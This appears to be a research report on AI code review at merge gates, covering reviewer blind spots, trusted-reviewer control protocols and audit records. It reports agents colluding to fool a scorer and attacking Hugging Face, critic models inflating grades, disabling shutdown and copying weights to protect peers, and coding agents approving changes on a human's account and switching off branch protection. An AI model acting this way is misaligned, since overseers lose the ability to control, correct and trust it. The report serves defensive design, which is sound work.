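When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs, Claude left 21% of the failures unfixed as reviewer and GPT-5.5 left 36%. Shared blind spots would explain this difference, but so would Claude's greater skill, since Claude also wrote far more working programs without help. When Claude wrote the programs, each reviewer left seven of the ten failures unfixed. Ten is too few for a reliable comparison, but the result gives no sign that being a different model helped GPT-5.5 find what Claude had missed.

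Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already removed most of the errors a reader could find. Claude took an average of 86 seconds per program, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. If so, a reviewer's success depends partly on how thoroughly the author checks its own work, and upgrading the authoring agent could lower the reviewer's recall.

Most merge gates ask the reviewing model for a verdict, not a replacement program, so the 13 working programs that GPT-5.5 broke don't correspond directly to false approvals. In a gate, the same mistakes might lead the reviewer to block sound changes or give bad advice that the authoring agent follows. Some fixes were also unlike ordinary debugging. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test system from reading the program.

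### Overlap between reviewers on planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, directly measured which errors different reviewers missed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Song compared reviews by Claude, in a new session without the original conversation, with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Google Gemini models.

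In the main comparison, Claude's review found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. Both found 35 of them, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so their misses overlapped more than chance would predict, though far from completely.

The missed errors overlapped more when Claude reviewed twice than when GPT-5.4 did the second review. Of the 94 errors that Claude's first review missed, GPT-5.4 found 29 and a second Claude session found only eight. Claude's two runs other than the first were weak, finding just 37 and 29 errors overall. But a reviewer that weak should still have found around 18 to 23 of the 94 if its misses had been independent of the first review's.

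A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews, a statistically significant difference. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from using two different models.

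Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about merge gates. Only a third of the material was code. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. The program compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English. It may therefore have undercounted Claude's findings and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. Song also couldn't check the stored Claude reviews against the model's original output.

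Planted errors are poorly suited to testing whether an author and a reviewer miss the same defects. Claude inserted them on purpose, so they aren't mistakes it tried and failed to notice. The experiment measures how much two reviewers overlap, but not how well either one finds mistakes that an author has missed.

### How often agents review their own product's changes

It is already common for an AI product to review its own changes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written changes in public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI product. The product that wrote the change reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269. These counts include 4,773 changes that had both kinds of review.

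Copilot accounts for most of the imbalance, because it both wrote and reviewed 166,442 changes. Without the changes that Copilot wrote, the split is almost even, with 41,703 changes reviewed by the product that wrote them and 37,754 by another product. Claude Code's changes almost always had a different product as their AI reviewer, most often Copilot.

The dataset records products but not the models they use. One product may use several models, and two products may share one, so a same-product review could involve two models and a cross-product review could involve only one. The dataset also doesn't record whether a person reviewed the change, and it has no list of known defects, so it can't show what any reviewer missed.

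Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on those by other products, and Devin and Amazon Q showed a similar pattern. This is at most weak evidence against favouritism, because the changes may have differed in size, language and difficulty, and more comments don't necessarily mean stricter review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a better test for future work, in which researchers would add known defects to realistic changes and compare reviews by the model that wrote the change, a related model and an unrelated one.

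### A different model or a fresh session

The experiments by Song and by Xiang and colleagues support using a reviewer from a second model family, but only if that reviewer is good enough. In Song's experiment, the weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found an average of 20% of the errors when it saw the original request, fewer than the 27% Claude found in a fresh session. A team that replaces a strong reviewer with a weaker one for variety could catch fewer defects. Adding a different model alongside the existing reviewer is safer, provided the gate can act on a defect that only one of them finds.

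A second model family also raises false alarms of its own. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in those models' knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

A fresh session is cheaper, but it has shown much less benefit. Claude's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could be due to chance. The fresh session also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. The two kinds of review found largely the same errors, with about as much overlap as between repeated reviews of one kind. This is what we would expect if author and reviewer share the same ignorance, since removing the conversation doesn't change what the model knows.

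There is still a reason to avoid repeated reviews in one session. When Claude reviewed the work a second time in the original session, its F1 score fell to 21.7%, significantly below that of a fresh review.

### Tests, static analysis and outside facts

Neither experiment covered the other main remedies, so the case for using them here rests on how they work and on evidence from other settings. They have an advantage over another language model because the defects they miss may have little to do with what a language model finds difficult.

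Tests help only if they don't repeat the author's misunderstanding. A programmer who thinks that three points are in line only when they form an angle of 0 degrees is unlikely to write a test for 180 degrees. The same goes for an agent that writes both the code and its tests, and a reviewing model that sees every test pass may become more confident that the wrong code is correct. It would be better for someone else to write the tests from the original request, before seeing the code. If a different model writes them, they may still miss the same cases.

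Random tests don't depend on anyone thinking of the right case, but they need a way to tell whether an answer is correct. Knight and Leveson had a reference program for this. When a change isn't supposed to alter behaviour, the old version of the code can do the same job. Finding rare faults also takes many tests. The missing 180-degree case made one program fail 231 times in a million, so 200 random tests had less than a 5% chance of exposing it.

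Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it, so it is consistent about the defects those rules cover. One of Knight and Leveson's programs failed to set a function's result on one path through the code, and none of their compilers checked for this. An analyser with a suitable rule would flag it every time, but it would flag the geometry mistake only if someone had written a rule for that too.

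Such a tool can be valuable even if its overall recall is low. In the worked example, the author and reviewer left 130 defects, nearly all of them hard. An analyser that finds 30% of hard defects and no easy ones would have only 6% recall on the full list, but it would cut the 130 defects to about 92. A third language model with 80% recall would leave about 102. Teams should therefore compare possible additions to a gate by how many of the defects missed by existing checks each would catch, and how many false alarms it would add.

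Facts from outside the change can make a hard defect easy to find. For example, a reviewer model that can read another service's configuration may detect that the service relies on the old value of a timeout. Current documentation can correct an error about how a library works that the author and reviewer share, and it would refute many of the false claims in Song's experiment that a tool didn't exist. The gate should fetch these facts from their source, because the author's summary of them may contain the same mistake as the code.

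Even with good sources, a reviewer can miss a defect that comes from a mistaken request. If a ticket asks for customer records to be deleted after 30 days when the law requires keeping them for 90, the author can follow the ticket, the tests can pass and a reviewer from any model family can approve the change. The gate can catch this error only by comparing the request with the law or sending it to a person who knows the law.

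## Collusion between models and the choice of a trusted reviewer

A reviewing model colludes when it recognises that a change is harmful and approves it anyway. This differs from a reviewer approving a bad change because it lacks the same knowledge as the author, since that reviewer would have flagged the defect if it had recognised it.

A reviewer that misses a defect and one that knowingly lets it through leave the same record, an approval with no serious findings. To tell them apart, a team could give the reviewer the same defective change many times with the same instructions, varying only who it believes wrote the code and what a rejection would lead to. If the model flags the defect in 18 of 20 reviews when the author is unfamiliar and in 4 of 20 when the author is a familiar agent, an inability to recognise the defect can't explain the gap. General leniency towards familiar authors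 still could, so the team would also need to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed the defect.

To collude with the agent that wrote a change, a reviewer would need a motive to help it, a way to recognise it as a partner, and either a signal from it or a shared expectation about what each would do. The evidence for these conditions comes mainly from an incident at OpenAI and from experiments in which models judged other models.

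### Agents that found each other at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them began communicating through Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages, by creating directories with messages in their names. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files, and reports that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

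Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete as intended. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they worked together on ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, but it apparently didn't read transcripts.

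Self-interest was the most common motive. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents (an agent could have several reasons). But some agents gave up their own chances of success to run experiments that could crash their own tasks and would benefit only the others, sometimes after another agent had pressed them to "honor" a commitment.

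OpenAI believes this behaviour began with training on an official tool for collaborating with other agents. Agents also learned to use improvised channels when that tool was switched off, and training reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply.

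### Models that protected the models they judged

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a reviewer's job of judging another agent's work. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses put seven models in the role of a critic at a fictional company. In some scenarios, the critic had to grade another model's work, which was bad enough that an honest grade would lead to that model's shutdown. Nobody told the critic to protect the other model, but all seven did so at significant rates.

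Some critics inflated the grades, the closest equivalent to a false approval. Others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical.

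The researchers call this behaviour "peer-preservation". They explain in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that the term describes what the models did and does not imply genuine intent. They also warn that a model that monitors other models could become less likely to flag their failures.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, also found that, in most scenarios, critics favoured models they had worked well with. The size of the effect was less stable, and Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, which suggests that the misbehaviour was usually deliberate. A small language model classified the transcripts, and the researchers checked only samples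 of its work by hand.

The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore a less likely explanation than reluctance to seriously harm whoever is being graded. Either would make a merge gate less reliable, but a team could reduce the reluctance by not telling the reviewer what a rejection will lead to.

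Researchers disagree about how far such experiments apply to ordinary use. Kahn reports that, in Google DeepMind's tests, models' attempts to save themselves almost disappeared when the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing the goal. The Berkeley team's lead researcher replied that its prompts contained no such language. Even so, the scenarios made shutdown the consequence of a bad grade, while an agent whose change fails review can usually try again. A company could accidentally give its reviewing model a motive to protect an agent if the model knew that rejections counted towards retiring that agent, as human reviewers' rejections count against a runbook in RADAR.

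### Recognition and signals at a merge gate

In the critic experiments, the model learned about the other model from a company file, its instructions or a summary of past interactions. At OpenAI, agents noticed traces of other agents' downloads and then introduced themselves on the message board. Neither case required a model to recognise another from the style of its work, and the studies of apparent favouritism between similar models don't establish whether a model can.

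A reviewer at a merge gate often doesn't need that skill, because the account name or the change description identifies the agent that wrote the change. Hiding these details would remove the easiest way to recognise a partner. But the agents on the message board cooperated without much proof of identity. Some began signing their messages cryptographically only after one had accidentally impersonated another, and they signed fewer than 1% of the messages that Wijk and colleagues identified up to 13 July. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

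The author can also send the reviewer signals in its description of the change, its code comments and its replies. A team can restrict this channel but can't close it, because the reviewer has to read the code. Two copies of the same model might not need signals if each could predict what the other would do. The OpenAI incident provides little evidence about coordination without signals, because the agents discussed their plans openly.

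One of Anthropic's risk reports examines "Limited opportunity for collusion" as one consideration and lists hidden backdoors in code as one way a model could cause harm. Models would have more opportunity to collude if they both wrote the changes and reviewed them at the merge gate.

### The closest cases to a merge gate

The OpenAI incident took place during a cybersecurity test, and the critic experiments used an invented company. Neither is a documented case of a reviewing model colluding at a merge gate. Such collusion may still have happened, since a successful case could look like an ordinary review mistake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations of AI misbehaviour to establish whether different instances of a model colluded. A company could ask the same question whenever a harmful change gets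 past its reviewing model.

Some episodes from the incident resemble parts of code review. One agent submitted a malicious draft change to a private Hugging Face codebase under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", with an equally bland description. The agent was deceptive as the author of the change, and it had marked the draft "do not merge", so it wasn't seeking approval.

Agents also reviewed each other's plans. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner through a compromised server, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the proposer complied. A different agent waited about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. A merge gate that counts a reviewer's silence as approval works the same way.

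None of the agents alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some saw no way to reach anyone, and others thought it wasn't their task. A team should therefore give its reviewing model a direct way to send a change to a person and tell it that reporting suspicious behaviour is part of the job. This wouldn't stop a reviewer from deliberately colluding, but it could lead one that noticed something wrong to report it.

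The investigation itself depended on a model reviewer. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident that they would have. Even with six days on site and about $400,000 of computing credits, they couldn't fully separate error from deception, so a company is unlikely to do so in the few minutes an automated review takes.

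### How a trusted reviewer works

A trusted reviewer is a model that a team considers unlikely to deceive it. This is often an older or smaller model, which may be less capable than the authoring agent. The reviewer reads each change along with the original request and rates how likely the change is to be deliberately harmful. People then review the changes with the highest ratings.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes a day and people read the 20 that the trusted reviewer rates most suspicious. At $50 per review, this costs $1,000 a day, compared with $50,000 to read everything. If the reviewer places 40% of deliberately harmful changes in that top 2%, each has a 60% chance of escaping human review. An agent that tries five times has about an 8% chance of escaping every time (0.6⁵), assuming the ratings are independent. Once a person discovers one attempt, the team can suspend the agent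 and re-examine everything it has written, a response that an ordinary bug would not justify.

Nearly all the changes that people read this way will be innocent. People will read 200 of every 10,000 changes, and if one in 10,000 is deliberately harmful, they will find at most one on average. They may well stop reading closely, as people seem to when approving an agent's commands. The team can measure how closely they read by occasionally adding a harmless test change that the human reviewers ought to catch.

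It's also hard to know which models deserve trust. Small models aren't necessarily trustworthy. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* found that smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect their colleagues more than larger ones did, though unevenly. Public release is no guarantee either, since GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and took part in the Hugging Face attack. An older model has a longer record to examine and may predate training on collaboration with other agents. The best evidence would come from testing whether the model, in the gate itself, reports harmful changes by agents it knows. An open refusal like Claude Haiku 4.5's is much less dangerous than an inflated grade, because the gate can respond to a refusal by sending the change to a person.

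### Trading ability for trust

A weaker reviewer misses more. Let s be the share of harmful changes that a strong reviewer catches when it is honest, w the share that the trusted reviewer catches and c the chance that the strong reviewer colludes. The strong reviewer catches (1 − c) × s on average, so it is the better choice on its own whenever

c < 1 − w/s

If s is 80% and w is 40%, the strong reviewer is better unless it colludes more than half the time. But a team can use both and send a change to a person if either one flags it. The table shows the pessimistic case in which the trusted reviewer catches nothing that an honest strong reviewer would miss.

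| Chance that the strong reviewer colludes | Strong reviewer alone | Trusted reviewer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 72% | 40% | 76% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

A strong reviewer and a trusted reviewer together catch at least as many harmful changes as either would alone, though they produce more false alarms. The benefit disappears if the strong reviewer can dismiss the trusted reviewer's warnings. In a pipeline like Cloudflare's, the trusted reviewer's warnings would have to bypass the coordinator and go straight to people.

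### Defects that the author chooses

The 40% in this example can't come from a benchmark of accidental bugs. A reviewer's recall on such a benchmark is an average,

recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

where each p is the share of defects of one kind and each r is the reviewer's recall on that kind. With accidental bugs, the shares depend on the mistakes that authors happen to make. An author that wants a defect to get through can choose the kind with the lowest r.

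In the earlier example of easy and hard defects, a model with 80% recall caught 95% of the easy ones and only 20% of the hard ones. Its recall would fall to 20% if the author planted only hard defects. The author would need some idea of which defects the reviewer tends to miss, which it could infer from its own weaknesses or from the reviewer's comments on previous changes. The problem is worse when the author is much more capable than the reviewer, because there are more defects that only the author understands.

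To estimate recall on chosen defects, a team can ask skilled people or a strong model to write changes with defects hidden from the trusted reviewer, mix them with sound changes, and count how many of the defective ones reach the top 2%. OpenAI's contractors did something similar when they wrote subtle bugs for CriticGPT to find. The estimate is still likely to be too high, because a real author may hide defects better than the testers do.

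A weak reviewer's best chance of catching a harmful change is to look for edits that the request doesn't justify. If an agent has a ticket to correct a spelling mistake and also edits the login code, even a small model can flag the extra edit without understanding the flaw in it. This won't help if the ticket is about the login code.

### Whether ordinary error matters more

One objection is that teams should worry about ordinary mistakes first. Even the best reviewer in the CRBugBench tests missed 28% of known bugs, while collusion at a merge gate remains hypothetical. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. When OpenAI ran preliminary tests with the instructions and software it uses for its Codex product, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of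 the original level. OpenAI also found that its "auto-review" model, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. That counts against the idea that models readily cover for each other, though the agents had no chance to adapt to this reviewer or communicate with it.

Replacing a strong reviewer with a weak but trusted one would usually do more harm than good. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 changes contain a serious accidental defect and one is deliberately harmful. If the switch reduces recall from 80% to 40%, 4,000 more accidental defects get through, a loss of $40 million at $10,000 each. Even if the strong reviewer always colluded, the trusted one would stop the harmful change only 40% of the time, so the switch would be justified only if that change would cause more than $100 million of damage.

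Adding a trusted reviewer is much easier to justify. It costs about $219,000 more, at Cloudflare's average of $1.19 per review plus $50 for each of the 2,000 changes that people read. This is worthwhile if the harmful change would cause more than about $550,000 of damage, or $5.5 million if such changes are ten times rarer. These figures again use the table's pessimistic assumption that the strong reviewer always colludes. If it colluded only one time in ten, the break-even damage would be ten times higher. Any accidental defects that people also found would lower the break-even figure.

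Nobody knows how often an agent will submit a deliberately harmful change, and the few known incidents are a poor guide because models are changing quickly. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last warning. OpenAI's training data partly supports this concern, since the more serious forms of unauthorised communication were increasing before the attack. A company whose software could do $100 million of damage has good reason to add a trusted reviewer now, but a team whose worst failure would cost $10,000 would do better to spend the money on finding ordinary bugs.

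## Who approved a change, and what the record proves

A team that requires a person's approval for risky changes also needs a way to confirm later that a person gave it. The usual evidence is the hosting platform's record. For each approval, GitHub stores the account, the exact revision, the verdict and the time, but not who or what was using the account.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the principle that nobody should complete a sensitive task alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a state government standard, explains that this protects against fraud, because a person who wants to commit it has to find an accomplice, and against error, because a second person may notice honest mistakes.

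Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, a guide from an audit firm, applies segregation of duties to software and says that at least two people should take part in every change. A company can set its platform to require a colleague's review of each change or approval of each release. It can also stop developers from releasing software themselves, or set up alerts for code changes and releases.

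A platform can only enforce approval by a second person by requiring a second account. If the approving account differs from the author's, GitHub treats the change as having a second person's approval. But an agent with a developer's login can submit an approval that looks exactly like the developer's own. Copilot's approvals, where a team allows them, carry Copilot's name.

### Agents on the lead's account at Bashi AI

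*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji, the company's technical lead, works with two other engineers and ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' changes and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. None had its own GitHub account, so they all used Manji's, which could open changes, approve them, merge them and alter branch protection.

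The study covers all 786 changes merged from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them (84%) to agents. Only 229 of those carried an explicit sign, such as a line crediting the agent as co-author. The other 428 came from the lead's account without such a sign. Transcripts were available for 342 of these, and they showed that an agent had opened 330.

Manji then matched approvals and merges in GitHub's records to commands in the agents' transcripts. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. The transcripts came only from the lead's computer. They began on 14 September because Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days.

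The evidence comes from one small company, and the person who directed the agents also analysed the data and wrote the paper, with Claude's help. Nobody outside the company has checked the results. But the most embarrassing findings concern the lead's own account, so I'm not very worried that Manji made the company look better than it was.

### Testing whether a merge was valid

Bashi AI's rule was that a change could enter the main branch or production (the version customers use) only with a non-author's approval and a passing required check. Manji wrote a program that tests past merges against this rule using GitHub's records, without assuming that branch protection worked. For each change, the program does the following:

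1. It finds the time of the merge and the change's final revision.
2. It looks for an approval of that exact revision, submitted before the merge by an account other than the author's. It ignores approvals that GitHub has dismissed or that the reviewer has replaced with a later review.
3. It finds every run of the required check on that revision that started before the merge, and selects the one that started last. This run must have passed and finished before the merge.
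4. It counts the merge as valid only if it finds both the approval and the passing check.

Suppose a colleague approves a change at 2:00, the author adds a commit at 2:05, the new revision passes its tests at 2:10 and the change merges at 2:15. The change has an approval and a passing check, but the merge is invalid because nobody approved the new revision. A second approval at 2:12 would have made the merge valid, unless the tests had finished after the merge, at 2:16.

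| Period and destination | Merges | Valid merges |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main branch | 263 | 263 (100%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 (40%) |

These figures leave out 63 changes by a bot that updates third-party libraries. During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges had none.

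Branch protection already enforced both conditions on the main branch, which makes the perfect score there less impressive. The test is more useful for finding merges that branch protection didn't cover. Checking all 786 changes took only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could easily run the test every night.

### The 71 approvals that agents submitted

Of the 263 valid merges into main, 192 were approved from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from the lead's account, and an agent session submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of those 71, the change also showed signs that an agent had worked on it.

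Nobody can now work out how many of these 71 merges were made without a human decision; the number could be anything from 0 to 71. Manji sometimes made the decision and had a session submit the approval, which is still a human decision. At other times, Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to review the change adversarially. Both kinds of approval look the same on GitHub, and Manji kept no note of which was which.

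| Question | Can GitHub's record answer it? | Can the agents' transcripts answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which account approved the change? | Yes | Yes |
| Did an agent submit the approval? | No | Yes, for the lead's account |
| Who decided to approve? | No | No |
| How much did a person read? | No | No |

We also can't assume that the other 192 merges had a thorough human review. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. This engineer gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and the other engineer gave it 4. Manji didn't have transcripts from the engineers' computers, so agents may have submitted some of those approvals too.

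Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they checked a change against something outside the diff. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, even though the required check had passed. GitHub would record this kind of review the same way as a quick glance at the code.

An auditor couldn't solve this problem by sampling more merges. A random sample of 25 of the 263 merges would include about seven that rest only on an agent-submitted approval, and each of those approvals would look like an ordinary one from the technical lead. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges of this kind had reached production.

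### How changes got past the gate

Agents sometimes switched the gate off. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine changes before restoring it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Further suspensions followed under a recorded emergency procedure. During the transition period, 17 merges into main or production broke the company's rule. Thirteen received an approval afterwards and four never did.

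A faulty script caused a different problem on 1 October. Branch protection was off for the emergency, so only the merge script was checking the test results. It read a combined status for each change instead of the result of the required check, and recorded four merges as having passed. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The company's change log listed all four as passing, so an auditor who relied on it would have found nothing wrong.

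On 14 October, an agent merged seven changes in 58 seconds. They were the top seven in a stack of eight, a series in which each change builds on the one below. Only the bottom change targeted main. The agent worked from the top down, merging each of the seven into the working branch below it, and branch protection didn't cover those branches. Each merge altered the next change down, so the agent merged six of the seven with approvals for an older revision and before any test of the new one had started. All six later passed their tests.

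These merges didn't break the company's rule, which covered only main and production. When the combined 1,325-line change was ready for main, GitHub dismissed the old approval, an engineer approved the new revision and the required check passed. This is a reasonable way to merge a stack, but the record can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as carefully as the separate parts. It also attributes the seven earlier merges to the lead.

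Conditional approvals also caused problems, even without a mistake by an agent. On 16 October, an engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise wrongly pass as valid. GitHub doesn't interpret the text of a review, so it recorded two ordinary approvals. Both changes merged without the fix.

Manji points out that none of these weaknesses is new. People shared accounts and wrote faulty scripts long before coding agents existed. The agents used the shared account and the scripts many times a day, so the weaknesses mattered more often.

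### Remedies and their limits

Most of Manji's remedies are still proposals. Three days after the study ended, the company had fixed the merge script, which now reads the required check on the exact revision, but the agents were still using the lead's account. The company planned to change this before its audit. There is no evidence yet of how well the other remedies work.

Giving agents their own accounts would let a reader of the record tell an agent's actions from a person's. It wouldn't stop an agent from approving a change, because on GitHub any account with permission to open changes can also submit reviews. The team still has to decide whose approvals count.

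It can require approval from a human code owner, as Anthropic also recommends, so that an agent's approval doesn't satisfy the rule. Neither remedy is enough alone. If Bashi AI had listed the lead as a code owner but let agents keep using the lead's account, all 71 approvals could still have counted.

A human owner can also approve without looking. From 28 September onwards, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the change had a new revision. In 29 of those cases, the author had only updated the branch with the latest version of main. One engineer said that approving again took "close to zero effort" when an update left the diff unchanged. Approving that quickly is sensible when nothing has changed, but someone who does it several times a day may eventually approve an important update without looking.

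Agents shouldn't have credentials that can change branch protection. Every settings change that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. Without those credentials, the agents couldn't have suspended the rule, but the lead still could have done so personally. In a small company, one person may have to hold the credentials for emergencies, so the team should at least log each use and have someone else read the log.

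Written instructions are a poor substitute for removing access. In August, Manji gave an agent a research task and told it to take no action, but it merged two changes. Manji later wrote 45 standing corrections for the agents. Technical controls fully enforced three of them, and 35 existed only as text.

To show who approved a change, a team needs a record that agents can't write. If an agent adds "approved by the lead" to a log, that is only the agent's claim, and so is a session number it puts in a review. The simplest reliable record is an approval from an account that no agent can use. Keeping the password secret isn't enough, because an agent may be able to operate the lead's logged-in browser. Even a reliable record doesn't show how carefully the person read the change.

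The other failures need different fixes:

| Failure | Possible fix | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A script misreads test results | Read the named required check on the exact revision | The check may not test the right things |
| Changes merge into unprotected working branches | Protect those branches, or review the combined change before it enters main | The reviewer may skim a large combined change |
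| An approval contains a condition | Request changes until the author meets the condition | The reviewer may forget and approve anyway |

GitHub also has an option to require approval from someone other than the person who made the last push. In some of the 71 merges, the lead's account had both updated the branch and approved the change. Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub counts such an update as a push, so the option might not have blocked these approvals. When GitHub's own coding agent writes a change, approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. This is a good rule, because someone who asks an agent for a change is closer to its author than to an independent reviewer.

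### What SOC 2 requires

Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, an audit in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Under the relevant one, CC8.1, a company authorises, documents, tests, approves and implements changes to meet its objectives.

The criterion doesn't mention a second person or say that the approver must be human. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) adds "points of focus", guidance on what a good control looks like. They include testing and approving changes before putting them into service, and having a process for emergencies. For that process, Manji expects an auditor to distinguish the 13 emergency merges that someone approved later from the four that nobody approved.

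In 2022, the AICPA revised the points of focus in its guidance but not the criteria themselves, according to EY (2022). Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* explains that the new version emphasises separation of duties, so that no one can approve or test their own work. A company doesn't have to satisfy every point of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says the company and its auditor should determine whether its controls materially meet the criteria.

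A model's approval could therefore meet CC8.1 if the company describes the control accurately and the auditor finds it adequate. The company would have to explain why the reviewing model isn't approving its own work, which is harder if the same product wrote the change. Results from replaying known defects through the gate would also help.

Bashi AI chose to offer a non-author's approval as its evidence, and an auditor would naturally assume that the lead had made any approval from the lead's account. The company plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in its system description, the part of a SOC 2 report that explains how the company's system works. Manji also proposes backing each one with a record that a person with authority made the decision. That can't be done for the 71 existing approvals, and no auditor has yet said whether disclosure alone would be acceptable.

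The SOC 2 requirements may change soon. The AICPA is taking comments on revised criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It has also proposed new criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

### Whether a model can be the second person

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for securing how organisations produce software, is much stricter about who can approve a change. Level 4, the highest in SLSA's *Source* requirements, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so a model can't be one.

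The two people who must agree to a change under the Level 4 rule can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent uploads a change under its own identity, the uploader isn't a trusted person, so the change needs two human reviewers. Bashi AI merged 192 changes on an engineer's approval, and the lead's account had opened 185 of them, mostly through agents. Those 185 would meet the rule only if the lead counts as having agreed to each change, and the records can't establish that.

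SLSA lets an organisation allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two-party review. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation has authorised for specific purposes and whose identity and code no single person can influence. The examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates outside libraries. An early SLSA working draft defined a trusted robot as one that could propose or approve changes, but the newer definition doesn't mention approval.

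This exception could exempt a reviewing model from the two-person rule, but the model still wouldn't satisfy the rule. I doubt a general coding agent should qualify even for the exemption. It writes whatever a developer asks for, so exempting it would let any developer with access put code into the main branch without a colleague's agreement.

A company that relies on model approvals could still aim for Level 3. At that level, SLSA requires the organisation to document its own technical controls and show that it has enforced them continuously. A rule that a named model must approve every change could be one of these controls. If anyone adds a revision to the branch while a control is off, the organisation has to restart its record for that control. The ten-second suspension at Bashi AI on 29 September would have reset that record.

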